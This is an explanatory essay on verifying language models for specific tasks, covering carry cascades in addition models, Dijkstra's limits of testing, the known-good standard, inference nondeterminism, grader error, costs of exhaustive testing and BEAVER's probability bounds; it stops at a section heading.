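# Verifying a language model for a specific task, and the limits of exhaustive testing

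## What it means to verify a language model for one task

Verifying a language model for a task means showing that it gives the correct answer on every input the task allows. A good test score isn't enough, because it measures only how often the model was right on the inputs tested. Software engineers have faced this gap for more than half a century, but it is harder to close for language models because nobody writes the rules they follow. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs are correct often enough. The people who trained it then have to find out what procedure training produced.

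Language models can fail even at easy tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on addition, with a hundred random problems at each length from one to a hundred digits. The systems included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every system except a version of Gemini that could run code, and most systems already made errors at a noticeable rate at twenty digits. By then, models from Google and OpenAI had won medals at international mathematics competitions. Success at a hard task is evidently poor evidence of success at an easier one, so anyone who claims that a model is correct has to specify the task.

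Addition is a good task for studying verification. A calculator can give the correct answers, and school arithmetic is enough to work out which sums are difficult. Researchers have also trained addition models small enough to examine in detail how they work.

### Tokens in, scores out

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score s the probability eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) places softmax at the very end of the computation. Software around the model then picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to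 the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and this repeats until the answer is complete. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop as standard practice.

For *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small models in which every digit is one token. The question "54321+77779=" is therefore twelve tokens long, and the model runs once for each of the answer's six digits. Commercial models split numbers differently. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, and Bie and colleagues found GPT-5 significantly more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, although the arithmetic is no easier at those lengths.

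If the software draws tokens at random, it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Claims of correctness are simplest when the software always picks the most probable token, because the system is then a fixed function from questions to answers.

A claim about such a function needs a task domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers. For five-digit addition, with leading zeros allowed, the domain runs from 00000+00000 to 99999+99999. The claim also needs a way to determine the correct answer for each input. For addition, an ordinary program can do this across the whole domain, and such a program is called a reference program. Many tasks people want language models to do have no reference program. Nobody can write one for "summarise this contract well", and "correct on every input" has no exact meaning for that task.

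### Carries, and carries that travel

To add two five-digit numbers, we number the columns from the right, starting at zero. The digits of the first number are then D4 to D0, those of the second D′4 to D′0, and those of the answer A5 to A0. The school method starts at column 0 and moves left. In each column, we add the two digits and any carry from the right, write down the last digit of the total, and carry a one to the left if the total is 10 or more. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) splits this method into two parts, adding the digits in the same position and carrying a one where necessary.

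Adding within a column is easy, because there are only a hundred possible pairs of digits. The carrying is where the trouble lies. If the two digits of a column sum to 10 or more, the column always sends a carry to the left. If they sum to 8 or less it never does, since an incoming one brings the total to 9 at most. But when they sum to exactly 9, the column sends a carry on only if it receives one. Several such columns in a row can therefore pass a single carry a long way, and this is a carry cascade. The sum 55555+44445 has one that runs the whole length of the number:

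| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5 + 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit, and the answer is 100000. If the final digit of the second number is lowered by one, the sum becomes 55555+44444, which is 099999. Changing that one units digit changes all six digits of the answer.

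A person adding on paper hardly notices a cascade, in which a carry passes through several columns, because the carry reaches each column just when it is needed. A language model outputs the leftmost digit first, so it cannot work in the same order, as Quirke and Barez (2023) point out in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. To get the leading 1 of 100000 right, the model must follow the carry through every column before it outputs any digits. Cascades are an edge case of addition, which means a class of inputs, often rare, that needs a step ordinary inputs do not.

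### How 99% can hide a complete failure

Quirke and Barez trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) to add five-digit numbers. It had a single layer, meaning one round of processing between input and output. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, and Quirke and colleagues later put its accuracy at about 99%. It could do 45+55, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9, but was unreliable on 445+555, where the carry passes through two such columns.

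The procedure that Quirke and Barez reconstructed from the model's internals explains this. To decide whether a digit receives a carry, it uses only the two columns to the right of that digit. The rule fails when a column sums to 10 or more and the next two columns to its left each sum to 9. Of the hundred possible digit pairs in a column, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9, so for random digits the chance of this pattern starting in a given column is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0045. In a five-digit sum the pattern can start in column 0, 1 or 2, but not in two of them at once, so the total chance of failure is 0.0135.

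A program that followed this rule would score 98.65% on random five-digit sums, close to the measured 99%. It would also get every sum in the failing class wrong by a large margin. For 445+555, it would return 0 instead of 1,000.

The program's 98.65% accuracy was measured on random sums, and it depends on those inputs as well as on the program. The input distribution is the probability of each input appearing, in a test or in use. The failure rate is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If an accountant uses the same program to check that two parts of a budget add up to 100,000, nearly all the sums will contain a long cascade, and the program will fail unless both parts are whole thousands. Its failure rate would be about 99.9% on the accountant's sums, compared with 1.35% in the test.

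Errors can also be scattered. The commercial models that Bie and colleagues tested often carried wrongly, or failed to carry, at borderline columns, where the total with any incoming carry was 9 or 10. These errors looked largely independent. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the measurements roughly fitted that formula. Any sum with a borderline column might therefore fail, but none is certain to. An accuracy of 99% is compatible with either clustered or scattered errors, so a user can't tell from that number alone which kind a model makes.

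### Testing and its limits

In the standard statement of the problem, Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that testing can be a very effective way to show that a program has bugs, but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". One wrong answer refutes the claim that a program is correct on every input, while a right answer shows only that it is correct on that input.

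Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally, because running a program on every input in a finite domain without finding an error proves it correct. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, notes that Dijkstra himself allowed for this. Running a language model on every input in the task domain is exhaustive testing, and where this is feasible, it leaves little room for dispute about whether the model is correct on the task.

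Dijkstra argued that exhaustive testing is seldom feasible. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he used the example of his university's computer, whose circuit for multiplying 27-bit numbers had 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications to test. At 2¹⁴ per second, trying each once would take about 30,000 years. He also thought testing a sample would be inadequate, because a sample can miss "whole classes" of critical cases. The single-layer addition model gives an example of such a class.

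Dijkstra argued that all of those multiplications must be correct, even though the machine will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life. Programmers write "x times y" without knowing which values x and y will take, so they need the multiplier to be right for any values. Developers who build a language model into a product are in the same position, since they write the code that calls the model long before they see what their users will type.

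Dijkstra's solution was to examine the inside of the mechanism rather than treat it as a black box. Black-box evidence consists only of inputs and outputs, while white-box evidence also includes the internals, which for a language model are its weights and the intermediate values it computes. Dijkstra's lecture describes studying the internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". A few tests can then be enough to cover the whole domain, though the conclusion depends mostly on the argument about structure.

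One part of this advice is hard to apply to language models. Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, and he warned against writing the program first and looking for a proof afterwards. Training produces a language model's weights before there is any proof, and no one designs those weights to be readable, so anyone who wants a white-box argument has to start by reverse engineering them.

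### The known-good standard

For their addition models, Quirke and colleagues tried to say what would be good enough when exhaustive testing is out of reach. An April 2024 version of their paper set out a standard that they called known-good, with three conditions:

1. People understand the model's mechanism, meaning the algorithm it uses and how its parts carry that algorithm out.
2. They have identified the edge cases of the task and tested the model on them.
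3. They know of no failure.

The paper added a rule of thumb for testing, which is that the model should answer one million questions without an error. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, so a million is one ten-thousandth of them.

Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. Understanding the mechanism requires white-box work. Researchers usually try to find the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the computation, and then test their explanation by intervening on the circuit. In ablation, they replace a component's output with a neutral value and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another to test what that value causes. The results can count against an explanation. Quirke and colleagues gave up two explanations of their five-digit model before they found one that the results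 supported.

Edge cases are found mostly by thinking about the task. For addition, questions were sorted by the number of columns through which a carry cascades, and the model's behaviour was examined in each group. The evidence is the test results together with an argument that the list of groups is complete. Black-box evidence is enough to establish that there are no known failures. It comes from running a great many questions through the model and comparing its answers with those of the reference program.

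The researchers' own models largely show why all three are needed. An explained mechanism is not sufficient by itself. Quirke and Barez understood their single-layer model rather well, predicted from their analysis that it would fail on long cascades, and then confirmed that it did. A clean test record was not enough either. A six-digit addition model and another that both added and subtracted each answered at least a million questions without error, the second on each operation separately. The April 2024 version of the paper did not yet call either model known-good.

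Another failure they report seems to justify that caution. An early model, asked to subtract a six-digit number from itself, put a minus sign in front of the zero. Only one random question in a million has two identical numbers, so a million random subtractions have a 37% chance of including none. A test of identical numbers finds the fault at once, but only if someone thinks of it. Cascades are easy to think of because they follow from the arithmetic, but a minus sign on zero is a quirk of the model, and a list of edge cases based on the arithmetic alone could easily omit it. An account of the mechanism is the only part of the standard that could rule out quirks nobody has thought of, and only to the extent that the account is complete.

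## Stating exactly what is claimed, and about which system

A claim must be precise enough to test before anyone can apply the known-good standard to it. "This model adds five-digit numbers" isn't precise enough. Suppose someone types 55555+44445 and the model replies "The answer is 100,000", while the reference program returns 100000. The claim must include a rule for reading replies that determines whether this one counts as correct.

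Somani (2026) states such rules explicitly in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The claim compares only the scores of the single and double quotation marks and takes the higher one as the answer, so the model could count as correct even if it scored a third token above both. The claim is legitimate but weaker than saying that the model will close the quotation, and a reader who skips the definition could easily confuse the two.

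A complete claim also needs a task domain, a reference program or another way to judge correctness, a decoding rule (how the software picks tokens from the model's scores), and a description of the system. The system includes the weights, the numerical precision, the inference software that runs the model, and the prompt template, which is the text the software wraps around the user's input.

### Three forms of claim

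Let M(x) be the system's answer to input x, R(x) the reference program's answer, X the task domain and D an input distribution. The strongest claim is that M(x) = R(x) for every x in X. For five-digit addition, that means all 10 billion sums.

A weaker claim is that the failure rate, meaning the probability that M(x) ≠ R(x) for x drawn from D, is below p with confidence 1 − δ. δ is the largest share of repetitions in which the testing method would give a false limit. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) state claims about safety and privacy in this form, for example that a model responds safely with probability at least 0.99 to prompts from a stated distribution of attempts to elicit harm. Such claims can also put a lower limit on the failure rate. They found, with 95% confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information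 on one set of adversarial prompts. They consider statistical claims the strongest obtainable for deployed systems, because white-box methods don't scale to large models. That may be right for general-purpose chatbots, but it needn't hold for a small model with one narrow task.

The third form is a proof that average accuracy, the expected share of correct answers for x drawn from D, is at least b. It has no δ because it relies on a mathematical argument instead of sampling. A simple example is the 98.65% calculated for the single-layer addition model's two-column rule. That result applies to the model itself only if someone also shows that the weights carry out the rule.

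| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) = R(x) for every x in X | A test of every input, or a proof that covers them all | Inputs outside X |
| Failure rate on D below p, with confidence 1 − δ | Independent random inputs from D, each with a graded answer | Which inputs fail, the failure rate on other distributions, and the chance that the sample misled |
| Expected accuracy on D at least b, proved | A mathematical argument from the weights | Which inputs fail, and accuracy on other distributions |

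A proof that a model is at least 99.99% accurate on uniformly random five-digit sums would still allow up to a million wrong answers among the 10 billion possible sums. The proven accuracy must exceed 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to rule out even one failure, which makes it a claim about every input.

### Random decoding

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a wrong answer is always possible if the software draws tokens at random without excluding unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.999 at each of the six steps of a five-digit addition. Picking the most probable token at each step gives the right answer every time, while drawing at random gives it with probability 0.999⁶, or about 0.994, and so fails about once in 167 attempts.

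When a model's answers vary between runs, a claim that it is correct must say how probable a correct answer is, and that probability can be defined in more than one way. A strict claim limits the chance of a wrong answer on each input separately. A looser one limits only the average over inputs and random draws, so an input that always fails can go unnoticed among thousands that rarely do. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of running the model several times and reporting its mean accuracy, known as Pass@1. A related measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. It would be a poor basis for verification, because a model that is right half the time scores 99.9% on Pass@10, yet a user who asks once still gets a wrong answer half the time.

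Fixing the seed of the random number generator removes this kind of randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed does not prevent numerical differences between runs, which need a separate remedy.

### The same weights can give different answers

In practice, even a system that always picks the most probable token often isn't a fixed function from questions to answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

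Rounding causes the differences. Computers round after each addition of ordinary floating-point numbers, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

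This fix slows inference. In a test with a smaller model, the same number of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the inference engine SGLang that builds on the same work. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that this mode reduces throughput by up to 52%.

Hardware can also change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small open models on three types of Nvidia GPU, always picking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Different text often, but not always, leads to the same final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition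 mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about nine percentage points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers.

A token changes when rounding shifts the two highest scores by more than the gap between them. Cooper and colleagues found near-ties spread so evenly that ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, and changes stop completely only with exact agreement. Longer answers are more likely to change. If each token changes with probability p, an answer of L tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. Cooper and colleagues' 16-bit measurements imply a p of very roughly 0.3%, which gives about 2% for a six-token answer and 95% for one of 1,000 tokens. The output of a model that writes only six digits is therefore much easier to reproduce than that of a model that reasons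 at length first.

Even on one GPU with one request at a time, the choice of inference software can change a model's score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on several inference engines. One reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference software and 61.9% with the popular engine Ollama. They traced such gaps partly to rounding and partly to the engines' default settings. They also surveyed 35,000 papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

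The prompt template can change the prompt without anyone noticing. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that tests running past midnight produced differences that looked like hardware effects. If someone tests every sum in the domain on one day, the results strictly apply only to prompts containing that day's date.

A tester can record the causes of all this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports outputs identical to the last bit whenever the GPU model, the weights as stored, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size all matched. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed weights, in which parallel parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Outside those routines, the system is a fixed function of the question and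 these conditions together. Anyone who claims correctness must therefore either fix the conditions or show that the answers are right under every combination of them that will occur in use.

Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the software handles overflow consistently. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converted a small Qwen model's weights to integers and got identical outputs on an Apple and an AMD processor. Karim, whose company sells related services, reports that the batch can still affect the numbers because the conversion rescales values according to the largest one present.

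The integer model is also a different system from the original. Its top token matched the floating-point model's at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. A proof about the integer model would apply to the original only with further evidence that the two agree. Somani's proofs have a similar limit because they concern a circuit computed in exact fractions. To connect them to the floating-point program that actually runs, Somani also tested that program on every input in the domain.

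Testers who have to keep the floating-point model can at least record the gap between the top two scores. Karim notes that if no score is off by more than ε, a gap larger than 2ε guarantees that the top token stays the same. A right answer should therefore stay the same on a different GPU if the gap is wide at every token, but it may change if any gap is narrow.

### Tasks with no reference program

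For summaries and advice, someone has to decide what counts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define a response as correct if humans judge it so, and they assume that the humans agree or follow a fixed protocol for settling disagreements. The claim "the model summarises contracts well" then becomes "reviewers following this protocol would accept its summaries". A tester can measure this, but the result is only as meaningful as the protocol. Part of the task may still allow an exact check by an ordinary program, which can confirm that every sum of money in a summary also appears in the contract but can't tell whether the summary left out an important clause.

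Human review is slow, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat such a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. Neither approach is safe. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers, and the weakest changed its verdict 32% of the time when the two answers swapped places, while better judges did so 12% to 15% of the time. A majority vote among several judges didn't reliably help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

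### How grader error limits the claim

At ordinary accuracy levels, testers can correct for an unreliable judge. Lee and colleagues give the example of one that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Under this judge, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%. Given both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true accuracy:

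true accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose the claim is that the model fails less than once in a million answers, and the grader is wrong about one answer in 1,000. Even if the grader passes every answer, the model might be failing once in 1,000, a thousand times the claimed limit. The grader could be missing every failure, so grading more answers doesn't help.

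Knowing which way the grader errs helps somewhat. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses TPR for the probability that the grader flags a wrong answer and FPR for the probability that it flags a right one. If the model's true failure rate is r, the grader flags a share FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r of all answers. If TPR is 0.999 and FPR is 0.001, a perfect model gets 1,000 flags in a million answers on average, and a model that fails once in a million gets about 1,001. Chance typically moves the count by about 32. A perfect model would need about 2.7 billion graded answers for an even chance of passing the test at 95% confidence.

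Even that assumes the tester knows the false positive rate exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate it from human-labelled answers. Estimating it to within about one in a million would take around a billion labels, and the labellers would have to be wrong less than once in a million.

An easier remedy is to have people recheck every flagged answer. This removes the false alarms if they check carefully, but it leaves the failures the grader missed. Those hardly matter if the grader misses only one failure in 1,000, though testers measure that rate on failures they already have, and a new model may fail in ways the grader detects less often.

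For addition, the reference program's arithmetic is reliable enough to trust. But the grader also includes the code that extracts the number from the model's reply. If that code misreads "100,000" as 100 once in every 1,000 replies, the tester has the same problem as with an unreliable judge.

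## When every input can be tested, and when it cannot

Once a claim is precise and the grader is reliable, whether every input can be tested depends on how much computation it takes. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) calls the space of addition and subtraction problems astronomical, with 10 billion questions in the five-digit task alone. But a single modern processor could run a small model on all 10 billion in about ten hours.

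### What a full test costs

A transformer performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token it processes. The addition models have about 10 million parameters, and a five-digit question with its answer is 18 tokens long, so one question takes about 3.6 × 10⁸ operations and all 10 billion take 3.6 × 10¹⁸. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a tenth of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, would take 10 hours to run them.

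Each extra digit multiplies the number of questions by 100 and makes each question slightly longer. The table assumes a fixed model size and processor speed, one model run per question, and work that divides evenly among processors.

| Digits per number | Questions | Tokens per question | One processor | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 18 | 10 hours | 36 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 21 | 7 weeks | 70 minutes |
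| 7 | 10¹⁴ | 24 | 15 years | 6 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 27 | 1,700 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 33 | 21 million years | 21,000 years |

Small models rarely use a processor this efficiently. A more cautious estimate comes from the training runs of Quirke and colleagues, which each covered up to 4 million questions and took up to an hour on a T4, an older and much slower GPU. Training on a question takes about three times as much computation as testing on it, so at that pace the full five-digit test would take about 800 hours, or five weeks. That is a long time to test a model that took at most an hour to train, but several machines could run parts of the test at once.

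Testing takes proportionally longer for larger models. The five-digit test would take about eight years on one processor for a model with 70 billion parameters, or three days on 1,000 processors, if the model gave the digits straight away.

These figures assume one run per question, although the model normally runs once per answer digit. One run is enough because a transformer of this kind predicts the next token at every position in its input, using only the tokens up to that position. The tester can therefore feed in the question followed by the correct answer and read all six predictions at once. If all six are right, the model also answers correctly unaided, because each correct digit it produces gives the next run the same text as in the test. If any are wrong, the unaided answer goes wrong at the first such digit. The result matches that of six separate runs, unless rounding differences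 change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

The same run also gives the exact probability of a correct answer under random decoding, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the six correct digits. The shortcut doesn't work for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the tester doesn't know that text in advance and has to let the model generate it token by token.

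### Domains small enough to finish

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested small transformers on every input in a domain and found a kind of failure that a sample had missed. The transformers' restricted design lets researchers extract what the models have learned as Python code. One task was to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols give 335,922 possible inputs (6 + 6² + … + 6⁷).

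One model got every list in a random sample right but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. It counted seven but answered six, because no training example had needed the answer seven and the model had no output label for it. Testing a second model with the same architecture on all 335,922 inputs found 42 wrong answers, all among the 222 lists in which one value appears six or seven times. Lee and colleagues then added training examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five answered every input correctly. This shows that the five models are correct on all lists of up to seven values, but it does not show that they are correct on lists of eight.

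Some practical tasks have even smaller domains. Somani's claim about closing quotations, which concerns a model the size of GPT-2, covers 1,280 prompts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. Users describe the part by choosing values for six features, such as geometry and surface finish, which gives 7,840 possible parts.

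### Open text

Testing every input is not feasible when an input box accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of exactly ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A billion processors, each testing a billion prompts a second, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years to test them all. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, the same processors would take about 30,000 years to test just those.

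Real inputs are usually much longer. In a chat product, the input includes the earlier conversation, which the software feeds back to the model at every turn. If the model can search the web or open files, the input also includes the text that comes back, which someone other than the user may have written. Random decoding means testing takes even more runs, because one run per prompt no longer shows everything the model might reply.

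Even addition takes much longer to test in this setting. If users can phrase each five-digit question in 1,000 ways, the ten-hour test takes more than a year. If any conversation can come before the question, no amount of hardware is enough to test every input.

### Ways to shrink the count

Developers can often shrink the domain by restricting what reaches the model. For example, ordinary code can accept two five-digit numbers, reject everything else and insert the numbers into a fixed prompt with no conversation history. Only 10 billion prompts are then possible. The developer still has to show that the code lets nothing else through, but ordinary software methods apply because the code is a short program written by a person.

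A tester can also avoid repeating work. The model's calculations for the six tokens "54321+" are the same in all 100,000 questions that begin with them, because each position depends only on the tokens up to it. Reusing shared calculations cuts the arithmetic for the five-digit test by more than half and requires no assumption about what the model has learned.

Since a + b = b + a, testing each pair of numbers in only one order would reduce the test to 5,000,050,000 questions, but this requires a proof that the model's answer doesn't depend on the order. The two numbers occupy different positions in the input, so the model may process them differently. Running both orders of every pair would settle this, but that is the full test again, so the tester has to prove the symmetry from the weights.

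Splitting the task into independent parts reduces the number of tests far more. In school addition, the units column has 100 possible digit pairs, and each of the other four columns has 200 cases, because each pair can occur with or without an incoming carry. Testing these 900 cases would be enough if the tester could prove that each answer digit depends only on its own column and the carry into it, and that the model always computes that carry correctly.

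Without such a proof, the reduction can hide failures. The early model that put a minus sign in front of zero failed when the two numbers were identical, which depends on every column at once. Tests that tried each column's cases with random digits in the other columns would most likely have missed this failure.

Developers can also make the parts independent by design. Suppose ordinary code splits a sum into columns, has the model add one column at a time, and passes the carry along. The model can then receive only 200 different inputs. If it gets all of them right, the whole system is correct for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding code is correct too.

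A well-chosen set of examples can't generally replace a proof about the model. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) showed this for yes-or-no tasks on strings of n bits in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They start with a correct model and construct, for each possible input, a slightly larger model that is wrong on that input and right on all others. A correct answer on one input rules out only the variant that fails there, so a tester who knows only the model's architecture must try all 2ⁿ inputs to rule out every variant.

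For the type of transformer analysed, the extra size is one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) and six more numbers in the vector that the network keeps for each token. Even if some mistakes are permitted, the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with n, as long as the permitted number of mistakes grows only polynomially.

The theorem shows that such variants exist, but not that training produces them. However, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found something similar in practice when they trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some transformers that had passed extensive checks without an error still failed on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one another.

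### Searching the possible replies

When software draws tokens at random, a tester who tries every input must also account for every possible reply. This is easy for addition, where each question has one correct answer and a single run gives its probability. If many replies are acceptable, the tester has to add up their probabilities, and there may be far too many replies to list. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that bounds the total without listing every reply.

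BEAVER takes a prompt and a program, such as a detector of insecure code, that passes or fails any complete reply. It calculates a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the model's reply to the prompt will pass. To do this, it builds a tree in which each branch adds one token. Each point in the tree is the beginning of a reply, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it.

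The lower limit starts at 0 and the upper limit at 1. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable partial or complete reply that it hasn't yet extended or checked. If the reply is unfinished, one run of the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and BEAVER adds each token as a new branch. If the reply is complete, the checking program passes or fails it. A pass raises the lower limit by the reply's probability, and a failure reduces the upper limit by the same amount.

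Both limits hold at every step, because the probabilities of the new branches at a point add up to exactly the probability of that point. A user can therefore stop at any time and have a valid result. The gap between the limits is the total probability of everything still unresolved.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that writes a shell command when asked to list a folder's files. The checking program rejects any command that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions), or the path of the password file. BEAVER stops when no unresolved point has a probability above 0.08.

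| Runs so far | What has happened | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First tokens found, including "ls" (0.60), "echo" (0.15) and "rm" (0.12) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18) pass as complete commands | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | "echo ~" (0.10) passes | 0.58 | 1 |
| 8 | "rm -rf /home" (0.09) fails | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight runs, BEAVER has shown that the probability of an acceptable command lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The difference of 0.33 is the total probability of the beginnings it did not extend. One of these is "chmod", which can only lead to an unacceptable command. If BEAVER had also checked unfinished commands, it would have rejected "rm" and "chmod" immediately, saving three runs and reducing the upper limit to 0.83.

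The search is feasible because few beginnings can be probable. A reply has only one beginning of a given length, so fewer than 1/ε beginnings of that length can have a probability above ε. For replies of at most L tokens, BEAVER resolves every beginning with a probability above ε in fewer than L/ε runs. With L = 32 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 runs, whereas a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁶⁵ replies of that length. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that expands one point per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs, since every such method has to expand the same points.

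They ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three safety tasks. They counted a prompt as risky if the upper limit on the probability of an acceptable reply fell below 0.9. When they tested Llama-3.3-70B for toxic text, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky, using an average of 511 runs per prompt. A method that sampled whole replies and added up their probabilities proved only 34 risky, using an average of 2,328 runs. Sampling wastes runs because a repeated reply adds no information, and even a new one usually repeats some of the same opening tokens.

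The advantage was smaller for insecure code, where BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky for the same model, compared with 130 for sampling. Another 120 remained undecided.

The method can also measure correctness. On 100 mathematical word problems whose answers are short formulas, it estimated the average probability that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answers correctly as between 0.343 and 0.356, after about 25 runs per problem. Sampling gave a wider range, 0.341 to 0.433, with twice as many runs.

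Spieker and colleagues build a similar tree for the manufacturing model but don't follow tokens with a probability below 0.5%. A version of the model trained on 15% of the parts got every held-out part right when the software always picked the most probable token. With random decoding, the average probability of a well-formed plan was at least 0.907. The remaining 0.093 comes from plans the tree left unexplored. Spieker and colleagues call this a risk that test accuracy hides. It could be one, but the upper limit is 1, so the calculation doesn't show that any of those plans is malformed. For a version trained on 70% of the parts, the lower limit rose to 0.974.

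Trees grow quickly when a model has many plausible ways to continue. The tree for the 70% version had 18 points on average and took less than a second to build. For a model that generates descriptions of molecules from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, the tree for each prompt had 13,150 points and took eight minutes to build, on average.

BEAVER has the same difficulty with replies that can be worded in many ways. In one experiment, 301 of the chains of reasoning sampled from a Qwen reasoning model ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could prove for only one of these 301 chains that the answer that followed was at least 90% likely to be acceptable, because each of the many possible phrasings of a refusal was too improbable to resolve.

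Each bound from BEAVER applies to one prompt, to tokens drawn with the model's unmodified probabilities, and to replies up to a fixed length. To cover a domain, testers have to repeat the search for every prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, mostly on a single GPU. At that speed, a domain of 7,840 prompts would take about 11 hours, and one of 10 billion would take about 1,600 years.

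## What a run of random queries establishes

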